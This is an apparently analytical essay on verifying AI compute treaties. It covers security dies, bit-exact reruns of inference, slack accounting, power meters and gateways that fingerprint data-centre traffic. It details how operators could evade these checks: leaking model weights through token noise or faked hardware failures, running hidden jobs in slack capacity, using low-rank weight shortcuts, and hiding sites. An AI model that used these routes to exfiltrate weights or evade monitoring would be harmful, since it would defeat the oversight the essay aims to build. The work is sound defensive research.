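
Allowing for noise gives a cheat some room to hide data. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that a cheat could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token, based on results from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). At that rate, 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days.

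Most of this noise is predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traced it to the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Rounding can make (a + b) + c slightly different from a + (b + c), and the order depends on the type of GPU, the software, how the work is divided among GPUs, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU processes together. When Cankaya kept all of these the same, the results matched to the last bit, even on different GPUs of the same type. The exception was software that lets parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which is now rare for inference.

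Cankaya then wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's calculations, including their rounding, on an ordinary processor. For a small language model, Qwen3-4B, all 71 million intermediate values tested in one attention block matched the GPU's exactly. A verifier needs only a hash of one set of values from near the end of the calculation, such as the last layer's output for the final token, because almost any earlier change would alter those values.

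Rerunning a random sample of 3,200 responses gives a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its responses. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, with 6,000 tokens in each prompt and response combined, this takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. Cankaya's figures suggest that doing this in a day would take at least 30 server processors, allowing for the extra work of imitating a GPU. A small security die couldn't do that much computation in a day, but it could record hashes of the inputs and outputs so that a separate facility could do the reruns.

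Training is harder to repeat exactly than inference. Cankaya tested only inference, and notes that some training software still adds numbers in an unpredictable order. DeepSeek uses predictable alternatives for its V4 models. *TAO* (2025) describes other systems that record rounding decisions so that a verifier can replay training on different GPUs, although this reduces performance and takes engineering effort. TAO itself accepts small differences, up to a set limit for each type of operation. In a dispute, the parties narrow their disagreement down to one operation, which takes little computation to check.

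A verifier could check a training run by repeating only a small part of it. Suppose a developer saves 10,000 snapshots during a run of 10^25 operations. The verifier picks 50 at random, repeats the training from each one to the next snapshot, and compares the result with the saved one. If a tenth of the intervals are false, the verifier has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one. The check takes 5 × 10^22 operations, or about 14 hours on 1,000 accelerators. The security dies could check individual operations within an interval, but they wouldn't have enough memory to rerun the whole model.

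### A correct job and a hidden one

An interactive proof, a Freivalds check, random recomputation and a complete rerun test only the declared work. A compute die that answered every chatbot user correctly would pass all four, even if it spent the rest of its time training a forbidden model.

Exact rounding can reveal a hidden job if the operator adds its requests to a declared batch. Processing the extra requests with the declared ones often changes the rounding in the declared responses, and a verifier who reruns the declared requests with the declared batch size will notice the difference. But Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes give identical results, and that batch size stops affecting the processing of prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek's V4 software removes the effect. A treaty could require software that keeps it, but a hidden job that runs separately from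 the declared batch would not affect the rounding of the declared responses.

Otherwise, the verifying state can only limit how much hidden work is possible. Compute accounting does this by subtracting the verified work from the most the chips could have done. The remainder is the slack:

slack = maximum capacity − verified work

The 16,000 accelerators in the licence example could perform about 4.1 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, at 10^15 operations per second each. If the operator declares work that uses 40% of this capacity, and the checks confirm all of that work, the slack is the other 60%, or about 2.5 × 10^25 operations every 30 days. A hidden job that used all the slack would pass the EU's 10^25 threshold in 12 days and the treaty's limit of 10^26 in about four months.

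The table shows how this changes if the security die switches the accelerators off for 55% of the month, or if the accelerators are 1.5 times as fast as declared. The verified work is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in every case.

| Situation | Maximum capacity in 30 days | Slack | Time for hidden work to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all month | 4.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 months |
| Off for 55% of the month | 1.9 × 10^25 | 0.2 × 10^25 | 4 years |
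| On all month, secretly 1.5 times as fast | 6.2 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 2 months |
| Off for 55% of the month, secretly 1.5 times as fast | 2.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 months |

The security die can greatly reduce the slack by switching off idle chips with the power switch from claim 2, but this doesn't remove the slack on chips that are in use. A declared training job might keep every chip on all month and still use only 40% of the chips' maximum speed, because the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. A hidden job might be able to use some of that waiting time, although it would also need memory and bandwidth.

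The last two rows show why the verifying state needs a trusted ceiling on capacity. Inspectors can't get one by testing the compute die's speed, because a die that reaches 10^15 operations per second in a test may be capable of more. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could use meters such as clock-cycle counters for compute accounting, but in this design the readings would come from the untrusted compute die. Inspectors could instead calculate a ceiling from the security die's measurements of time and energy, assuming the compute die is as efficient as the best known chip made on a similar process. This ceiling would be safer, but it would overstate the slack for most chips.

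### How much work does an answer prove?

Even with a reliable ceiling, the verifying state has to decide how much work to credit for each verified job, because honest operators may do more than they declare. Scher and Thiergart point out that training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later, so a developer might declare 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. In the 40% example, counting this extra work would raise the verified share to 60% and reduce the slack by a third.

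A dishonest operator would exaggerate the declared work to make the slack look smaller. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several ways to do so. The operator could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, declare code containing calculations that the chips never perform, or declare a model whose answers are unusually easy to predict.

A specially built weight matrix could allow such a shortcut. Suppose an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix is the product of two thinner ones, 8,192 × 512 and 512 × 8,192. Multiplying data by the two thin matrices in turn takes one-eighth of the operations and gives the same answer, apart from rounding. A Freivalds check tests only whether the answer is correct, so it would accept this one. The verifier could look for such patterns in the weights, or require the exact rounding of the full calculation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*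 suggests also asking for exact intermediate results, which would make shortcuts harder.

A treaty could also require the compute die to fill its idle time with work that is easy to check. The security die would send the compute die a random number, and both would use it to generate the same two large matrices. The compute die would multiply them and return the product, which the security die would verify with a Freivalds check. Because the security die generates the matrices itself, it doesn't have to trust the compute die to supply them.

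The filler work would waste electricity, and the credit for each matrix product would have to allow for shortcuts such as Strassen's method, published in 1969, which multiplies large matrices with about an eighth fewer operations each time it divides them into quarters. The interlock would also have to block outside connections, or another accelerator could do the filler work. Even then, secret arithmetic units could run a hidden job while the declared ones did the filler work.

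Hidden work is less useful if its results can't leave the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 0.1 bits could leak per token. At that rate, the 16,000 accelerators in the example, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, would need about a month to leak a 1-terabyte model. Exact reruns could close most of this channel. But some hidden jobs have very short results. At the same rates, a 300-byte description of a software flaw would fit into 24,000 tokens, which one accelerator could produce in 12 seconds.

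## Is it better to audit more of the package, or to check from outside it?

A hidden job with a 300-byte result can escape all of the security die's checks on declared work. To try to close such gaps, a treaty could require that part of the compute die be opened to inspectors, that each rival bloc supply its own security die, or that power be measured independently. It could also leave the package closed and require a record of what enters and leaves the data centre. Of these options, only measuring power would reliably have exposed the false count in the June example.

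### Opening only the compute die's boundary

A designer who refuses to show inspectors the compute die's arithmetic units might still agree to show them its data ports, memory controllers, and start-up code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* comes close to proposing this. It calls for open, heavily vetted designs for secure boot (a start-up process that blocks unapproved firmware), which chip companies would build into their leading chips.

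Open start-up code, stored in permanent memory that inspectors had checked, would hash the firmware correctly. An open memory controller with its own connection to the security die would return the HBM's actual contents. Open ports would let inspectors confirm which links exist and where they lead.

The biggest gain would be against specially signed firmware. The same report suggests that cancelling the maker's keys could give a verifier the power to approve firmware. A treaty could go further and require signatures from both states, so that neither could load its own version. A cheater would then have to find a flaw or alter the silicon before the factory finished it.

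Inspectors would also have less to examine. If the boundary contained 5% of the H100's roughly 4 billion standard cells, the Bochum group's error rate would give about 67,000 false alarms per die instead of more than a million. But nobody has shown that the method works on features as fine as the H100's. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that even a well-resourced state probably can't prove that a finished leading-edge chip is compliant without destroying it. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding no problems in a sample doesn't prove that the rest of the batch is compliant.

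Auditing the boundary would still leave the compute die's interior closed to inspection. A memory controller that worked correctly would return a forbidden model that the arithmetic units had encrypted to look like random data. Correct start-up code would load the approved firmware even if a hidden processor next to it was running something else. An audited boundary would probably have prevented June's false count if altered firmware had produced it, but the count would still have been wrong if the maker had left half the arithmetic units unconnected to the counter.

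Partial opening would also come too late for chips already in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Two security dies from rival blocs

In the fallback design from Aarne and Petrie, the two blocs' security processors follow the same specification, everything passes through both, and the device locks if they disagree. A backdoor in one processor is of little use without a matching backdoor in the other. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the pair, as long as the blocs didn't collude.

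In the June example, the compute die would send 3 × 10^20 to both security dies. Each would add the date and sign the number, and the outputs would match. The verifying state would receive two valid signatures on the same wrong number. Pairing protects against a security die that falsifies its output, but June's error came from the compute die.

A pair also needs a mechanism for comparing the outputs that both blocs trust. Aarne and Petrie would protect it with an enclosure, or with several nested enclosures from different blocs. If a disagreement locks the accelerator, a bloc could design its die to disagree on a secret signal and so shut down its rival's accelerators.

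Aarne and Petrie see a similar risk in a simpler scheme, in which each bloc makes the device that governs the other's chips. A deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism could let the bloc that made the device restrict the other's chips unexpectedly. They therefore consider the scheme promising for enclosures but not for the processors inside them.

They expect redundancy to be affordable, and give the example of security rising from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost. Duplicating the compute die would protect better against false results, but having rival chips repeat every job would roughly double the cost. Repeating a random sample of jobs costs much less.

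### Measuring power from outside

A power meter provides evidence independent of the compute die's reports. Suppose an accelerator uses 200 watts when idle and 1,000 watts at full speed, and that power rises in proportion to work. An accelerator that did one-ninth of its maximum work in June would average about 290 watts. The one in the example ran at full speed and would average 1,000 watts, so even a crude meter would show that its report was false.

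Smaller violations are harder to detect. If the operator declares work that uses half the accelerator's capacity and secretly uses another 5%, average power rises from 600 to 640 watts. A warmer room or a slightly less efficient die might explain the difference. The operator could also declare a job that needs unusually little power and overstate how much it needs. An untrusted compute die could support that claim by wasting power while inspectors calibrate their meters.

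*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a cautious upper limit on hidden computation from a power trace, but calls it an open question how well such measurements can constrain a deceptive operator.

A job affects how power draw changes from moment to moment as well as its average, so a fast sensor may show whether the pattern fits the declared job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) looks for this evidence in a GPU's supply current, and cites a public set of H200 power traces recorded at 10 megahertz. A compute die could try to imitate the expected pattern, but it would have to do so while running the hidden job.

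Operators can add sensors to existing data centres, and inspectors can secure the sensors separately from the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that small margins of error might require a sensor for every chip, which means making and installing millions. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. The paper considers such methods most useful where a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm. That amount shrinks as developers find ways to get the same capabilities from less computation.

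### Fingerprinting the data centre's traffic

Cankaya and colleagues try to do without any chip that both states must trust. They would put a gateway on every link between a cluster and the outside world, leaving the links between accelerators alone. Each state relies on its own electronics in the gateway. The shared parts are simple optical components, such as splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that both states receive the same signal. The protocol works as follows:

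1. Inspectors confirm that every connection out of the cluster runs through a gateway, and the two states keep the site under physical monitoring.
2. A device from each state commits to a random number. Both devices then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them, so neither state can choose the result.
3. The gateway uses these random numbers to overwrite the parts of each packet's header that a sender could use to hide a message. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most signals hidden in their timing.
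4. A processor that the verifying state trusts hashes the contents of each group of packets. Only the hashes go to the verifying state, and a splitter gives the operator a copy to check.
5. The operator stores the contents, with a record of which requests and answers belong to each hash.
6. Later, the verifying state picks some hashes, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
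7. The facility reruns the declared work, rebuilds the packets and hashes them. A match shows that the declared work could have produced the recorded traffic.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The facility needs both requests to check that hash.

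The overwriting in step 3 matters because even trivial choices can carry data. A sender that can choose between two port numbers for each connection can leak more than 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya et al., 2026) only sketches the secure facility. It places the facility inside the operator's data centre so that confidential data never leaves the site. Three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifying state and one by a third party, examine the same data, and no verdict leaves the facility unless they agree.

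Rerunning AI work takes fast accelerators, which the verifying state may not trust either. In Cankaya's solution, a small trusted computer gives an accelerator the inputs but withholds the output that the operator claimed, so the accelerator can't simply copy it. The trusted computer then compares the two outputs itself.

Harack and colleagues prefer a neutral data centre that both states build and secure together. Such a facility could serve many sites, but the operator would have to send its most sensitive data there, at least in encrypted form.

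### What the fingerprints cost and miss

For a cluster of 100,000 Hopper GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that every token leaves in its own uncompressed packet with about 200 bytes of overhead.

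A demonstration gateway would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, by its designers' estimate. Their software simulation handled only about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, but nobody has yet tested the complete gateway.

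The protocol also assumes the building is sealed. A hidden radio, signals on the power lines or even changes in heat could carry data past the gateway. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them, and suggests filtering the power lines and jamming radio signals.

Some leaks go through the gateway itself. Answers can carry hidden data unless the facility can reproduce them exactly. An operator can also leak data by faking hardware failures and choosing the token at which each answer breaks off. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 real failures a day, and faking that many could leak roughly 1,000 bits a day. At that rate, a 300-byte description of a software flaw would take about two days to leak.

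Hidden computation can therefore continue behind the gateway, but the operator risks exposure by exporting a large result. To look for the computation itself, Cankaya and colleagues recommend additional checks, including measuring how busy the chips are and tapping the cluster's internal links.

The basic version was designed for models that answer users. Training needs more, because most training traffic never leaves the cluster. Cankaya suggests either sealing off the whole training cluster as one unit or tapping its fast internal links, which would be harder and more expensive. Harack and colleagues add that a record of traffic may not be enough to verify AI systems that use the internet, because these systems can send and receive data in many ways.

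### Data centres that nobody declared

A gateway can't record traffic from a building that the verifying state doesn't know about. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out of scope, so a treaty would need other ways to find undeclared sites.

Electricity use is one clue to where large AI computing sites are. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would use electricity data, which states may share more readily than other intelligence, to choose sites for inspection. But Scher and Thiergart report that computing performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, newer chips could do the same work with about 12 megawatts. By their figures, about 500 data centres already had a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a 12-megawatt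 site would be much less conspicuous.

A state could also generate its own power and hide the building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site could support a training run needing 100,000 H100-equivalent chips, but only under demanding conditions. According to the paper, underground sites would be easier to maintain and would make cheating easier overall, partly because the operator could disguise construction as mining or civil engineering.

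Expiring licences would soon disable chips diverted to a secret site, but would not affect chips that a state secretly makes without security dies or older chips that it stockpiled before the treaty. Aarne and Petrie therefore want a registry of chip factories and of AI chips that lack these controls.

### What would a security die still add?

A gateway records a cluster's traffic but can't identify which accelerator produced it. With a security die in each package, inspectors could match the accelerators in a building to a registry. Harack and colleagues suggest sending cryptographic challenges every few seconds, which would leave an operator little time to modify hardware unnoticed.

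A security die could also record finer detail than the gateway, such as when its own accelerator was on and its accelerator's power use, while the gateway would have only the cluster's combined output. With an interlock, the die could also monitor traffic between accelerators. This would be especially useful for training, where the gateway has little to record.

The clearest addition from a security die is enforcement. Closing a gateway isolates the cluster, but the accelerators inside can keep computing. A security die that controls their power can stop them. Harack and colleagues point out that the verifying state doesn't have to issue the licences. The operator could issue them while the verifying state watched, which would reveal when each chip was licensed without letting a rival shut the chips down. But the operator could then renew its own licences in a crisis.

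### The six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups verification methods into six largely independent layers. Each is meant to provide separate evidence of compliance, so that a weakness in one doesn't defeat the rest.

| Layer | Related methods | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Opening the compute die's boundary | Untrusted suppliers, and older chips that may need replacing |
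| Network taps | Traffic fingerprints and interlocks | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power measurements, combined with reruns of declared work | Imprecise readings, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Safe ways for staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Questioning staff about declared work | People may lie successfully |
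| National intelligence | Searching for undeclared sites | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

The report classes flexHEG devices as network taps because they are separate from the AI chip. A security die with an interlock belongs in the same class. But when the security die signs an operation count from the compute die, the evidence is only as reliable as the compute die's own security features. Treating the signature as a separate layer in a treaty would therefore count the same evidence twice. A second security die from a rival bloc wouldn't add a layer either.

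Harack and colleagues use a similar division between mechanisms on the AI chip and mechanisms elsewhere. A security die counts as off-chip under their definition. As with other off-chip devices, the two states could make it together in an older factory, which is an important advantage. But Harack and colleagues think that states could build and install some off-chip devices within months, whereas installing a security die has to wait for new packages.

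They suggest that states could run two systems in parallel, one using the chips' confidential computing features and the other using network hardware. A flaw in the chips' keys would then not affect the network records. A security die could strengthen either system, but if both relied on the same die, they would be less independent of each other.

### Does an audited die give false assurance?

The main objection to auditing only the security die is that its trusted signature can make an untrusted report look reliable. An official who reads that a jointly inspected chip signed a figure may not ask whether the chip measured it. Butterworth's forged TPM measurement is a serious example of this problem.

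Cankaya also doubts that rival states can agree to trust the same chip. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics both sides could trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely minimal chips. For that reason, Cankaya advises researchers to give low priority to general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rivals must both trust. A security die is much simpler than an accelerator, but it still needs a processor, firmware and secret keys.

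The argument for the security die is that it gives a cheat more to falsify. Without it, the operator in the June example needed only one false number. If the die measures power and running time itself and controls the traffic, that number also has to be consistent with 1,000 watts, thirty days of activity and a record of everything that crossed the interlock. The signed records also last, so years later the verifying state could compare them with an engineer's testimony or analyse them with better software, and the operator couldn't rewrite them.

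Cankaya makes a similar case for combining imperfect checks. An overt adversary can keep attacking until something works, but a covert one fails if anyone notices a single attempt. Cheating is a bad bet when

q × L > G

where q is the chance of detection, L the cost of being caught and G the expected gain. Every additional check can raise q, although it can also produce false alarms. Cankaya warns that if a cheat can plausibly blame a mismatch on a malfunction, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, the checks deter less. The two states would need an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches before the first one occurred.

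Whether the security die raises q depends partly on how the verifying state reacts to it. Suppose inspections, intelligence and other outside checks have a 60% chance of detecting a violation, and the security die's measurements independently have a 30% chance. Together they have a 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%, chance. If the state relies so heavily on the die that it cuts its outside checks until they have only a 30% chance, the total falls to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, which is lower than the 60% it would have had without the die.

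The objection is therefore strongest against a die that only signs the compute die's reports, which adds almost nothing to q and could still encourage the state to relax. A die with its own power sensor, clock and interlock makes a real contribution, provided the outside checks continue. A treaty could fix the minimum number of inspections in advance and require the die to sign its own measurements separately from the compute die's figures. June's report would then have listed 3 × 10^20 operations as reported by the compute die and 1,000 watts as measured by the security die.
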